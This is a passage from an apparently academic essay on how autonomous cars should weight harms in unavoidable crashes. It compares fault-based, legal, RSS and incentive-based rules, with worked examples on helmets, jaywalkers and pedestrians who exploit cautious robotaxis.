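In Lost Runners, three men are competing in the Stockholm marathon and have good reason to believe the route is closed to traffic. Misleading signs send them the wrong way, and they jump over a barrier in front of a car. The driver can hit them or a man on his way back to work. Here Kauppinen thinks the driver should steer towards the one man. Like Tom, Dick and Harry, the runners are three people who caused the danger, so neither causation nor numbers can explain why the verdicts differ.

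The difference lies in responsibility. According to Kauppinen, a person is at least minimally responsible for a risky situation if she meets three conditions:

- She was in a position to know that her action would create a non-negligible risk of such a situation.
- She could have done something else without unreasonable cost to herself or others.
- She acted voluntarily.

The lost runners don't meet the knowledge condition, so they keep their full claim to protection. Tom, Dick and Harry would also have kept theirs if they had been fleeing a terrorist attack, because they would have had no reasonable alternative.

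Kauppinen then claims that a person is liable to harm in an unavoidable crash if and only if she is at least minimally responsible for creating the situation and someone can shift the risk to her. Under his principle of Required Risk-Shifting, anyone who can shift a risk from a person who is not liable to one who is must normally do so, ideally in proportion to the degree of liability, and must not shift risk the other way. This principle takes precedence over his principle of minimising relevant harms, but other considerations, such as a special duty to one's own child, can override it.

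The argument for this is about luck. Tom, Dick and Harry gambled and lost, which philosophers call bad option luck. If the truck hit Sven, he would have bad brute luck, because he took no significant gamble. Many egalitarians think it unfair to make one person bear the loss from another's gamble. Kauppinen adds that people like Sven, who had no real chance to avoid the danger, could reasonably object to a principle that ignored responsibility. The runners have a weaker complaint against Kauppinen's own principle because they could have slept off the party instead.

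This is a good argument for setting f below 1. But weaker complaints still count, and the argument doesn't show that three of them add up to less than Sven's full one. Kauppinen also appeals to the intuition that Sven could permissibly use a special shield to deflect the truck towards the runners, while they could not permissibly deflect it towards him. Anyone who doubts the original verdict will probably doubt this intuition too.

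One might also object that the robbers threaten their victim, whereas the runners threaten nobody and only force Ricky to choose. Kauppinen replies that the unfairness is the same, because Sven would still suffer for the runners' choice. That seems right, although this difference gives the runners a better claim to some protection than the robbers have.

### Why the user of the car may be liable

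If a careful driver can be liable to harm, so can someone who merely rides in an autonomous car. Kauppinen imagines Jerry, who keeps his car well maintained and updated. Freak circumstances send it off the road towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. It can hit her or crash into a ravine, and either would probably kill or gravely injure someone. Kauppinen argues in seven steps that the car should choose the ravine:

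1. Even a conscientious user is at least minimally responsible for choosing to do something that she should know may endanger people who are not liable, assuming she had a reasonable alternative.
2. Anyone who is responsible in this way is liable to harm to some degree.
3. So a conscientious user is liable, to a low degree, if the danger comes about.
4. A person sunbathing in a park is not liable to harm from traffic.
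5. If the risk must fall on one of these two people, and no other moral consideration intervenes, a third party who can direct it must direct it towards the one who is liable.
6. The programmer is, and should be, a third party to both.
7. So the programmer must make the car direct the risk, or the larger share of it, towards its user by default.

Kauppinen expects critics to reject the first step. He takes their objection from *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, where Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that a person whose autonomous car crashes did nothing that other users don't do and "was simply unlucky". Kauppinen replies that bad luck may remove blame without removing liability. Following Nyholm, he adds that a user resembles a manager, who shares responsibility for what her staff do.

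The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin were discussing who should pay for a crash and who should take the blame, not whom the car should hit. They accept that users knowingly take part in a practice that endangers others and should bear its costs, but they reject singling out the user whose car happened to crash. In Thomas Nagel's example, a driver hits a child who runs into the road. Nagel thinks that chance greatly increases the driver's blame if he was driving slightly carelessly, but not if he was entirely without fault. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that no driver is entirely without fault, since every driver knows that cars kill people, and that the slightest fault cannot make luck matter so much. They would have all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance.

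If every car followed Kauppinen's rule, each user would accept a small extra risk in advance, much as each pays an insurance premium, although a death like Jerry's would still fall on one person. If the rule caused one extra death a year among a million users, each would face an extra annual risk of one in a million. Kauppinen similarly says that accepting a minute chance of dying to spare someone else is far less demanding than accepting almost certain death.

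The third-party premise matters because Kauppinen leaves open whether a human driver in Jerry's position may refuse to steer into the ravine. Any such permission would not pass to the programmer, as with strict priority. Kauppinen would let users choose settings that sacrifice them more readily, but not settings that guarantee their survival at an outsider's expense.

The conclusion is narrower than a general duty to protect outsiders. In TWO CARS, both people chose to travel by car, so if both drove carefully they are about equally liable and the car should simply minimise harm. The proviso about alternatives also excuses some users. Kauppinen accepts that a driver taking a heart-attack victim to hospital may not be liable at all. The same could be true of disabled people who have no other way to get to work, yet they have the most to gain from autonomous cars.

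### Steering by lottery

Jerry's liability is low, so ideally he and Janey would share the harm, but only one of them can be hit. Kauppinen suggests that the car could choose at random, with perhaps a 4/5 chance of endangering Jerry and a 1/5 chance of endangering Janey. Software could easily make this kind of weighted choice, unlike a human driver.

If Jerry and Janey face equal risks, a weight cannot reflect a small difference in liability the way the lottery can. A weight of 0.99 on Jerry sends the car into the ravine every time, just as a weight of 0.1 would. However, the lottery's split of 4/5 to 1/5 seems a large gap for someone whose only fault was going for a drive.

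When the risks are unequal, the lottery increases the expected number of deaths. If the car in TUNNEL swerved with a probability of 4/5, the occupant's risk of death would fall from 0.60 to about 0.48, but the child's would rise from 0 to 0.18. Expected deaths would therefore rise from 0.60 to 0.66.

### A child, a jaywalker and a passenger

A young child who runs into the road helps cause the danger, and may be breaking a traffic rule, but does not understand the risk well enough to be responsible for it. On Kauppinen's account, the child in TUNNEL therefore keeps a weight of 1 and the car swerves. A parent who let go of the child's hand may be at fault, but that is no reason to discount the child. A teenager's weight would depend on what they could be expected to foresee.

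A crash in Santa Monica, California, shows how hard it can be to assign fault even without a dilemma. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child who had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Education Week (2026) that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened an investigation into whether the car had exercised appropriate caution, given the school and the children nearby. If a car approaches such a place too fast, its maker or operator helps to create the danger, but a rule based only on the last second would attribute all of that danger to the child.

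An adult who jaywalks is usually responsible for the risk, but being hit may be out of proportion to the offence. The teaching handout *The Ethics of Driverless Cars* asks whether jaywalking would become a capital offence, with the car as judge, jury and executioner. Kauppinen can answer that the car does not punish anyone. It hits the jaywalker only because it would otherwise endanger someone else, and a person can be liable to bear that risk without deserving it. A slim majority of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to favour law-abiding people.

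But this answer does not show how much a blameless person should have to suffer to spare a careless one. Suppose the car can stay in lane, which gives a jaywalker a 0.50 risk of death, or swerve and certainly break a cyclist's wrist. If the wrist counts as 0.05 of a death, the car stays in lane only if f is below 0.10. A designer could rule out that choice by never letting f fall below, say, 0.20. But at 0.20, the car would still impose the 0.50 risk on the jaywalker to spare the cyclist any risk of death above 0.10, which seems too harsh for a moment's inattention. A designer could instead set f at 0.9 for minor carelessness, which would affect little beyond close cases, and reserve low weights for people who deliberately create serious danger.

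Passengers raise a different problem because Kauppinen's argument depends on their having chosen to travel, and a child in the back seat made no such choice. Suppose Jerry's daughter is in the car with him. Driving into the ravine would expose each of them to a 0.60 risk of death, and hitting Janey would expose her to the same risk. If Jerry's weight is 0.8 and his daughter's is 1, the weighted risk is 1.08 for the ravine and 0.60 for hitting Janey, so the car hits Janey. Required Risk-Shifting does not settle this case, because the car cannot shift the risk to Jerry without also shifting it to his daughter.

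A robotaxi passenger chose the ride, but the operator chose to put the car on the road and profits from every trip. Even if the operator is more responsible than the passenger, fault-weighting puts the danger on the passenger, only because she is in the car and no manoeuvre can shift bodily risk to a company.

### The criminal-law version

The criminal lawyer Ivó Coca-Vila (2017) reaches some of the same verdicts by a different argument. In *Self-driving Cars in Dilemmatic Situations*, he argues that crash rules should follow the conditions under which criminal law justifies harming one person to save another. Two principles govern these conditions. Under the principle of autonomy, a person must bear the misfortune that threatens her unless someone else is responsible for it. If someone else is fully responsible, she may act in self-defence against him. If he is only partly responsible, she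 may still shift the danger to him, provided the interest she protects is not much less important than the one she harms. Under the principle of solidarity, an uninvolved person may have to accept a minor harm to spare someone a far greater one.

These conditions include a test of proportionality, which Kauppinen's principles leave to judgement. A cyclist could shift a risk of death to a careless pedestrian to save her own life, but not to avoid a bruise.

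Coca-Vila also refuses to add up lives. In one of his cases, about ten young adults rush recklessly across a road, and the car can avoid them only by killing an elderly cyclist. He thinks the car must hit the young people, because they negligently caused the conflict. He compares the cyclist's life with each of theirs separately, so their number doesn't matter. In the formula, sparing the cyclist would require an f below 0.1 if everyone faced the same risk. For Coca-Vila, ordinary negligence is enough, and he would reach the same result with a hundred young people.

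His verdict probably does not even depend on their negligence. The danger threatened the young people first, and even blameless people in their position could not shift it to an uninvolved cyclist. Coca-Vila would therefore probably have the car stay in its lane in Lost Runners, where Kauppinen would have it swerve. *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice* reaches a similar conclusion about a full school bus about to hit a deadly obstacle. Its driver would not be justified in swerving into a pedestrian on the pavement, but the law might excuse him. A justified act is lawful, whereas an excused one remains unlawful but goes unpunished because of the pressure on the person who did it.

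The two accounts conflict most sharply over an emergency braking lane. A car can save its passenger only by entering the lane, where two children are playing in the sand. Kauppinen's principles would direct the danger towards the passenger, who chose to travel, since small children are not responsible for being there. Coca-Vila would have the car enter the lane and kill the children. The lane exists for cars with failed brakes, so in his view anyone in it bore the danger from the start. He compares this to a driver who pulls out of the way of a runaway lorry, leaving two children behind him exposed. The comparison is too weak to support such a harsh result, because that driver only stops shielding the children, whereas the car steers into them.

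Coca-Vila is more persuasive when both sides are careless. If a pedestrian steps out suddenly in front of a car that a motorcyclist is following too closely, braking will kill the motorcyclist and not braking will kill the pedestrian. Coca-Vila finds no relevant difference between the two, so he would have the car choose at random. This prevents programmers from acting on prejudice and gives both people an equal chance. Unlike Kauppinen, he does not adjust the odds.

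He also treats a missing helmet as relevant. In his example, the car is about to hit an unhelmeted motorcyclist, who would die, but could change lanes and hit a helmeted one, who would suffer mild injuries. Coca-Vila would allow the lane change only to protect a vastly greater interest. He thinks saving a life justifies imposing mild injuries on the helmeted rider, but might not justify a broken bone. A 0.30 risk of death is far too much by that standard, so if the unhelmeted rider in HELMETS were ahead in the car's lane, the car would have to hit him. Kauppinen's account gives no reason to discount the unhelmeted rider, because going without a helmet did not create the danger.

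### Whether a car can recognise fault

A car can often detect that a traffic light is red, that someone is outside a crossing or that a vehicle is travelling the wrong way. These facts bear on causal and legal fault. To apply Kauppinen's account, it would also need information about what people could foresee and whether they had a reasonable alternative. The handout on driverless cars describes two drivers going the wrong way up a one-way street, one confused and the other malicious. Their cars could move in exactly the same way.

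Kauppinen thinks humans are fairly good at such judgements. Cyclists who assume everyone will give way to them annoy us more than cyclists who just didn't see us. He thought cars of the near future could not read such cues in time, and he saw this as a reason to limit their use around people or to have humans take over in busy areas. When he wrote, test cars still sometimes misread traffic lights. Perception has improved greatly since then, but even a perfect view of three people jumping over a barrier would not show whether race officials had sent them the wrong way.

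Uncertainty about fault should weaken the discount. If a designer sets *f* at 0.2 for reckless people, and the car estimates a probability *q* that the people ahead are reckless, their expected weight is 1 − 0.8*q*. In RUNNERS, that weight falls below one third only if *q* is above 0.83, so the car must be fairly sure they are reckless before it stays in lane. In TUNNEL, the weight falls below the threshold once *q* exceeds 0.43. If the car could not tell whether the small figure ahead was a child or a reckless adult, and gave each an even chance, it would hit the figure.

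The cues may also be unfair. In Kauppinen's stories, the drivers work out what is happening partly from how the runners look. A car trained to do the same could learn to treat certain clothes, neighbourhoods or ages as signs of recklessness. Insurers and courts can correct such mistakes when they divide the costs, because they have months to find out what happened, but a car has only a second or two to decide and a death can't be reversed.

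Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who worked on the problem with Ford, proposes a rule that requires much less knowledge. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he argues that when someone creates a conflict by breaching a duty of care, the car should resolve it with that person, "without bringing other people into it". The car still owes that person care and must do everything physically possible to avoid a collision. It may cross a double yellow line to miss a cyclist if the other lane is empty, but not if it would hit an oncoming car that is obeying the law.

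In RUNNERS, this car brakes as hard as it can and stays in its lane. It would probably do the same in Lost Runners, because it responds to the breach regardless of the reasons for it. The rule is easier to program than Kauppinen's and makes the car more predictable for people who obey the law. But the rule gives no guidance when a tree falls or the brakes fail, since nobody has breached a duty. It also treats a small child who runs out much like an adult, unless the duty of care makes allowances for age.

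### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) defined mathematically who is responsible for a crash. Their paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, presented Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) on behalf of Mobileye, an Intel-owned maker of driving systems. They estimated that proving a car a thousand times safer than a human driver would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and more after every software change. They therefore looked for rules under which they could prove that a car would never cause a crash, even if others might still hit it.

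RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. For the first rule, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider the worst reasonable case. The car in front brakes hard, and the car behind keeps accelerating until it reacts, then brakes more gently. The minimum safe distance is

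d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v₀² / 2B

Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car, v₀ the speed of the front car and ρ the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during that time and must then brake at no less than *b*. *B* is the hardest braking it has to expect from the front car. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose, for illustration, that both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it reacts and 44.1 metres while braking, a total of 54.35 metres. The front car covers 25 metres before it stops, so the safe distance is about 29 metres. If the rear car had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, it would need the full 54 metres, and traffic would hardly flow. Shalev-Shwartz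 and colleagues therefore want regulators to help set the response time, *a*, *b* and *B*.

Once the distance between two cars becomes unsafe, RSS specifies a "proper response" for each, and a car that fails to make it is responsible for any resulting crash. If the rear car gets within 29 metres and does not brake as required, it is responsible for hitting the car in front. A similar formula covers sideways distance. If two cars are side by side and one drifts towards the other, it must stop drifting and is responsible if they collide. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that there will be no collisions if everyone responds properly. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) independently proved this for movement along the lane, using a computer theorem prover.

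Responsibility for hitting a pedestrian depends on who had priority. On a typical residential street, people on foot have priority and cars must allow for their movements. At a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, the car may assume that she will stay on the pavement. If she steps out while the car still has room to brake, it must do so. If she steps out too late for that and the car hits her, the car is not responsible.

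*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as an obligation not to drive aggressively, together with a permission to drive assertively. That permission affects who is in danger long before a crash, because a car that may assume people will obey a red light can drive past them faster, leaving less room for anyone who doesn't. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes a related method that predicts where other road users might go but leaves out behaviour for which they alone would be responsible. In effect, such planners already discount some risks to people at fault, without anyone having chosen a value for *f*.

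However, RSS does not rank possible victims. If another road user responds improperly, the car must take evasive action if it can do so while still responding properly to everyone else. In RUNNERS, swerving would hit the person on the pavement, so the car brakes in its lane instead. Fault-weighting leads to the same choice if f is below one third, but RSS does not compare the numbers of people or their degrees of fault, so the car would do the same if the three were lost marathon runners. In HELMETS, where the car must hit one of two riders, RSS could identify who had caused the emergency but has no rule for choosing which rider to hit. Gerdes notes that the car would still follow some default.

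A designer could combine the two approaches by giving a lower weight to anyone who had failed to make the proper response. This would make fault measurable, but only in terms of speeds, distances and priorities, so Tom, Dick and Harry would get the same weight as the men the marathon's signs had misled.

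## Incentive-weighting: choosing the rule for its effect on behaviour

Under incentive-weighting, the designer picks the weights that will lead to the least total harm over the years, once people know the rule and have adjusted to it. A designer who gives less weight to harm to reckless people because it seems fair may also hope that this will make people less reckless, but under incentive-weighting that effect is the only justification for doing so.

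Suppose a set of weights *w* leads to N(w) dangerous encounters a year, with an average of D(w) expected deaths in each. Incentive-weighting minimises N(w) × D(w), whereas harm minimisation makes D(w) as low as possible and takes N(w) as given. A rule that kills more people per encounter can therefore cause fewer deaths overall if it prevents enough encounters. A car that always did the opposite of what harm minimisation requires would have to prevent the share of encounters shown in the table to keep total deaths the same.

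| Case | Expected deaths under harm minimisation | Expected deaths under the opposite choice | Share of encounters it must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUNNEL | 0.60 | 0.91 | 34 per cent |
| GROUP | 0.60 | 3.01 | 80 per cent |
| TWO CARS | 0.05 | 0.21 | 76 per cent |
| RUNNERS | 0.80 | 2.40 | 67 per cent |

In TUNNEL, cars that always stayed in lane would save lives only if they deterred more than a third of the people who now step into the road, which is a large share. In TWO CARS, the person in B has done nothing that a rule could discourage. HELMETS needs its own calculation, because extra helmets would save lives mainly in ordinary crashes.

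### Where incentives and fault part ways

Fault-weighting and incentive-weighting both usually discount people who create danger, but the two rules can differ. Suppose a truck sheds its load in front of the car, which can avoid it only by hitting one of two law-abiding riders, only one of whom wears a helmet. Neither rider is responsible for the danger, so fault-weighting gives both a weight of 1. Incentive-weighting might give the unhelmeted rider less, to encourage other riders to wear helmets. Now suppose a man recklessly runs into the road. Fault-weighting discounts him, but incentive-weighting gives no reason to do so if no crash rule would have influenced him or anyone like him.

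A small child can be neither blamed nor deterred, but the child's carers can be deterred. In his reply to Millar on Practical Ethics, Roger Crisp suggested that if cars could not recognise people who stepped out deliberately, perhaps all cars should continue regardless, and that carers should then be warned even more firmly about letting children play near roads. If enough carers responded, incentive-weighting would give the child in TUNNEL a weight below 1 because of a carer's lapse, which fault-weighting would not do. This is a serious objection to incentive-weighting.

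### When a helmet stops paying

In HELMETS, a harm-minimising car hits the helmeted rider because her risk of death is 0.30 and the other rider's is 0.50. Goodall objected that such a car targets people who paid for safety and spares those who did not. A designer could reverse the car's choice by giving helmeted riders a weight of 2, which raises the score for hitting her from 0.30 to 0.60. The question is how much either rule would change helmet use.

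Let *c* be a rider's chance of an ordinary crash in a year, and *s* the chance that an autonomous car selects her because of her helmet. If the risks in HELMETS apply to every crash, her annual risk of death is 0.30 × (*c* + *s*) with a helmet and 0.50 × *c* without one. Wearing a helmet therefore raises her risk of death only if 0.30*s* exceeds 0.20*c*, which means that cars would have to select her for her helmet more than two thirds as often as she has ordinary crashes.

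Forced choices between two riders are surely much rarer than that. Suppose *c* is 1 in 100 and *s* is 1 in 100,000. The helmet then lowers her annual risk by 0.001997 instead of 0.002, so the car's rule removes about 0.15 per cent of the benefit. One commenter in *[LINK] Utilitarian self-driving cars?* argued similarly that a rider who gave up her helmet because of smart cars would be accepting a fine in return for slightly better odds in a rare kind of crash.

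Riders who are almost undecided about wearing a helmet could still respond. Each rider's dislike of helmets can be measured as the extra annual risk of death she would accept to go without one. If these figures are spread evenly from 0 to 0.004 among a million riders, about half of them wear helmets. If cars that must hit one of two riders always hit the unhelmeted one, a helmet lowers annual risk by 0.002005, 8 in a million more than under harm minimisation. That would persuade about 2,000 more riders to wear one, saving about four lives a year in ordinary crashes. Cars would face about five such forced choices a year, and hitting the unhelmeted rider in all of them would cause one extra death in total. On these assumptions, the harsher rule saves a net three lives a year, because forced choices are so rare that the rule causes few extra deaths, even though their rarity also makes the incentive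 weak.

This result depends on riders noticing a change of 8 in a million. If fewer than a quarter of the 2,000 noticed it, the harsher rule would cause more deaths than it prevented. The riders who started wearing helmets were also almost indifferent beforehand, so they value the extra safety only slightly more than the comfort they gave up. If the designer accepts that valuation instead of counting only deaths, the four lives saved provide almost no benefit to weigh against the extra death.

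The car could also ignore helmets and choose between the riders at random. With these numbers, that would have half the effect on helmet use and cause half as much extra harm, and it would end the penalty for wearing a helmet.

### Steering towards the sturdier car

Goodall raised the same problem about cars. If a severe collision is unavoidable, a harm-minimising car hits the vehicle with the higher safety rating. Another commenter in the discussion of utilitarian cars worried that people would stop buying safer cars if other cars were programmed to always target them.

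The helmet calculation works for any kind of protection. If a feature lowers the risk of death in a crash from *u* to *p*, it stops being worth having when *s*/*c* exceeds (*u* − *p*)/*p*. For a car that halves its driver's risk, that happens when *s* exceeds *c*. For a feature that lowers the risk only from 0.100 to 0.095, it happens when *s* is about 5 per cent of *c*. Harm minimisation takes account of any difference, however small, so among otherwise similar cars it could most easily cancel out the benefit of modest improvements. Car buyers are also better placed to respond than riders, since safety ratings are public and a car is a large, deliberate purchase.

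Some features protect people in the other vehicle. Engineers call a vehicle more crash-compatible if it does less damage to the vehicles it collides with. Goodall considered a car that tries to hit the more compatible of two vehicles, and found this unacceptable even though it might improve safety. The incentive is worse than in HELMETS, because a buyer who chooses a less compatible vehicle to avoid being a target endangers everyone she might hit, while a rider who leaves her helmet at home mostly endangers herself.

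Goodall also cites differences between drivers in identical cars. A woman is 28 per cent more likely to die than a man of similar age, a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, and a drunk driver is twice as likely to die as a sober one. A harm-minimising car with facial recognition might therefore aim for men, the young and the sober. Drivers can choose whether to drink, but they cannot change their age or sex to avoid being hit, so incentive-weighting would give a reason to correct only the preference for hitting sober drivers. The case against using sex or age needs another basis, such as equal treatment.

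### Playing chicken with a cautious car

People respond more readily to behaviour they see every day. Millard-Ball's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* treats crossing the road as a game of chicken between a pedestrian and a car. Today pedestrians usually give way even when they have priority, because they have far more to lose and the driver may be drunk or distracted. An autonomous car is neither drunk nor distracted and obeys the law, so if it has room to brake, a pedestrian can safely step out in front of it and a cyclist can safely take the whole lane.

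Millard-Ball imagines city centres in 2050 where pedestrians cross at will and traffic barely moves. Planners could put up fences and enforce jaywalking laws more strictly, or they could give the streets to pedestrians. According to his university, UC Santa Cruz, he also finds that these delays may slow the adoption of autonomous cars.

In these encounters the car can still stop, so its passengers are delayed but no crash rule applies. But a pedestrian who trusts the car too much may leave it too little room to stop. Planners might reasonably welcome some of this change in behaviour, since pedestrians would gain time that passengers lose.

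The prediction assumes that pedestrians know which cars will stop. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* notes Millard-Ball's caveat that people may be unable to tell autonomous cars from human-driven ones while both share the road. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) models this uncertainty for pedestrians and cyclists. The caveat applies much less to today's robotaxis, because their sensors make them easy to recognise.

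### A fleet with two kinds of car

Yoo (2023), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence from an Economics Perspective*, turns Millard-Ball's argument into a formal game and proposes a remedy. A pedestrian is crossing illegally in front of a car, and each can go or stop. The pedestrian's payoff is *c* if the car stops for her, *e* if she stops and *a* if they collide, where *c* > *e* > *a*. If every car is certain to stop, she does best to go, and the car's best response is to stop. This is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither side would gain by changing its choice alone.

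Yoo's remedy is to have some cars that protect outsiders first and others that protect insiders first, which would also accommodate people's different moral preferences. Only the first kind stops if the pedestrian goes. She cannot tell them apart, but she knows the proportion *p* that protects outsiders. On average, going gives her p × c + (1 − p) × a, while waiting gives her *e*. She therefore goes only if

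p ≥ (e − a) / (c − a)

Suppose a pedestrian values waiting at 0, crossing first at 1 and a collision at −1,000. She crosses first only if at least 99.9 per cent of cars protect people outside the car, so she would stay on the pavement if about one car in a thousand did not stop.

Below the threshold, the only equilibrium is for her to wait while both kinds of car go. Above it, there is a second equilibrium in which she goes, outsider-protecting cars stop and insider-protecting cars keep going. Yoo calls this efficient and wants enough outsider-protecting cars on the road to make it possible. But if she meets an insider-protecting car in this equilibrium, it hits her. A designer trying to minimise deaths would prefer the first equilibrium, which has no collisions.

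Yoo's insider-protecting car also goes further than strict occupant priority. In the dissertation's numerical example, hitting the pedestrian counts as a loss of 0.1 for this car and stopping as a loss of 0.2, so it hits her rather than stopping, although stopping at a crossing rarely endangers anyone inside. Yoo explains that under normal conditions these cars would obey traffic rules and stop, and would keep going only when a crash was unavoidable. But then neither kind of car would hit a pedestrian who left it room to brake, and the threat meant to keep her on the pavement would disappear.

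### What people do around real cars

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a milder threat. Their vehicle became more likely to slow down as it approached a pedestrian, but there was always some chance that it would not yield. Each of 27 people crossed its path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and participants took small steps to match. Pedestrians won 57 per cent of the conflicts. They behaved as if a collision would be only as bad as losing about three seconds, perhaps because at that speed they mainly wanted to keep the vehicle from coming uncomfortably close. If so, a car could edge forward to discourage people from pushing in front of it, without seriously endangering them.

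A safety operator riding in the vehicle made three emergency stops. The participants involved said afterwards that they had been testing the operator and would otherwise have been less aggressive. Three incidents prove little, but they match Millard-Ball's prediction, since people took more risks when they knew someone would stop the vehicle.

Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, found the opposite tendency. They trained models on close encounters recorded in American cities and used them to simulate many more, in which pedestrians gave way to automated cars more often than to human-driven ones. The automated car in the recordings was a data-collection vehicle with conspicuous sensors, so pedestrians may have been wary of an unfamiliar machine. That wariness could fade where robotaxis are common.

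In conventional traffic, cautious driving can encourage pedestrians to take risks. *Wait or cross?* (2026) cites a field study of 319 jaywalkers in Nanjing by Zhang and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to rush across when a vehicle slowed, stopped or swerved. Yoo cites a 2021 review of laboratory games in which people often played more selfishly against computers and sometimes learned to exploit them.

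Reports from cities with robotaxis are mostly anecdotes. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* quotes a driver who goes out of turn at stop signs because she knows the Waymo will stop. By contrast, Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* reports that in one week the journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymos that failed to stop as he crossed a street in San Francisco. The company told him that its software predicts whether a pedestrian will cross. Pedestrians therefore cannot rely on such a car to stop whenever they step forward.

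Waymo has since made its cars drive more assertively. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) describes cars that start rolling before a pedestrian has fully cleared the crossing. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that they now cross a double line to pass a stopped delivery truck. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at the company, said in remarks reprinted by the website Human Progress that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. He did not mention people exploiting the cars' caution, so the change is only weak evidence that this had become a serious problem.

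Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* predicts that cyclists will stop checking before they merge and that delivery drivers will double-park in front of robotaxis. So far, the evidence shows that some people exploit the cars' caution to save a few seconds. Bolder driving may discourage them without any change to the weights the car uses in a crash.

### Forcing a car off the road

A more serious possibility is that someone deliberately steps out to cause a crash. If cars swerve in TUNNEL, a malicious adult could expose an occupant to a 0.60 risk of death by standing in the road. Crisp thought the case for staying in lane was much stronger against such a person than against an innocent child. He preferred a car that could tell them apart, and suggested staying in lane for both only if no such program existed.

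On the figures for TUNNEL, the second policy, continuing regardless, saves lives only if it prevents more than 34 per cent of encounters. If it deterred every malicious person and nobody else, more than a third of the people who stepped out would have to be malicious. Nothing in the robotaxi reports suggests a share close to that. Stepping out to make a car swerve is also dangerous, because the car may notice too late or have nowhere to swerve.

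If the car could recognise malice, it could deter adults without endangering children. Giving malicious people any weight below 0.66 would keep the car in its lane. Fault-weighting would support the same discount, so incentives add little to the argument, except that publishing the rule might prevent some attempts.

Cameras may do more to deter pranksters. One commenter in the discussion of utilitarian cars pointed out that a prankster would be less tempted to step into the road if the car then sent his picture to the police. Prosecutors can also act on a failed attempt, and they have time to find out whether the person meant to cause harm. Liability law can similarly influence careless drivers. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019) presents a model in which human drivers may take less care once autonomous cars make the road safer, and well-designed liability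 rules help to prevent this.

### Rule consequentialism and its difficulties

Incentive-weighting fits with rule consequentialism, the view that an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. Those consequences include what people do because they expect others to follow the rules. For example, a rule that let doctors kill patients for their organs would make people afraid of hospitals, so it could do more harm than good even if each killing saved several lives. A rule consequentialist could similarly accept 0.20 extra expected deaths in HELMETS if sparing helmeted riders led enough people to protect themselves.

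The effect depends on what people believe the cars will do, so a maker might be tempted to announce that its cars spare helmeted riders while secretly programming them to minimise harm. If everyone believed the announcement, more riders would wear helmets, and the cars would avoid the extra deaths that the announced rule would cause. But engineers and crash investigators would probably expose the secret, and people can hardly have accepted a rule that works only while they are deceived about it. The maker therefore has to publish the rule it uses and follow it even when, as in HELMETS, the rider in front of the car has already ignored the incentive to wear a helmet.

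People may not learn a crash rule just because it is published. The driver in Austin could learn from daily experience that Waymos stop, but few motorcyclists will ever see a car choose which of two riders to hit. They would have to read about the rule, believe it and remember it when they set out. A maker could also change the rule in a software update without anyone noticing for years. SFist notes that nobody outside Waymo knows the full extent of its recent changes, even though those affect how the cars drive every day.

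Even riders who know the rule have little reason to act on it. In the helmet example, a rider without a helmet already accepts an extra 0.002 annual risk of death from ordinary crashes. A crash rule that spares helmeted riders would add 0.000005 to that. Someone unmoved by the larger risk is unlikely to care about the smaller one, unless a widely reported death makes it vivid. A fine for riding without a helmet would be more noticeable and would not kill anyone. Rule consequentialism recommends the best available set of rules, so it would favour a harsher crash rule only if that rule saved more lives than fines, better helmets or advertising would.

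Many people would object even if the harsher rule worked. Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means, and a car that hits the unhelmeted rider so that others will wear helmets seems to do that. A defender could reply that the manoeuvre passes Quong's test, since it would still spare the helmeted rider if the other lane were empty. That is true, but it does not explain why the designer chose to hit the rider with the higher risk of death, a choice made for its effect on other riders.

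The defender has a better reply if the rider knew the rule and could easily have worn a helmet. He then had a fair chance to avoid the extra danger, as a person does when a law threatens a fine. The reply does not work for the child in TUNNEL, who could do nothing to avoid being hit as a warning to other parents. A designer could lower a person's weight only for conduct that the person could reasonably have changed. This would protect the child but give up any lives that might be saved by frightening parents, so a rule consequentialist would need a further reason to accept it. Ignoring helmets avoids the problem in HELMETS, because whichever rider the car hits, it does not hit him as an example to others.

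## How the rules work inside a motion planner

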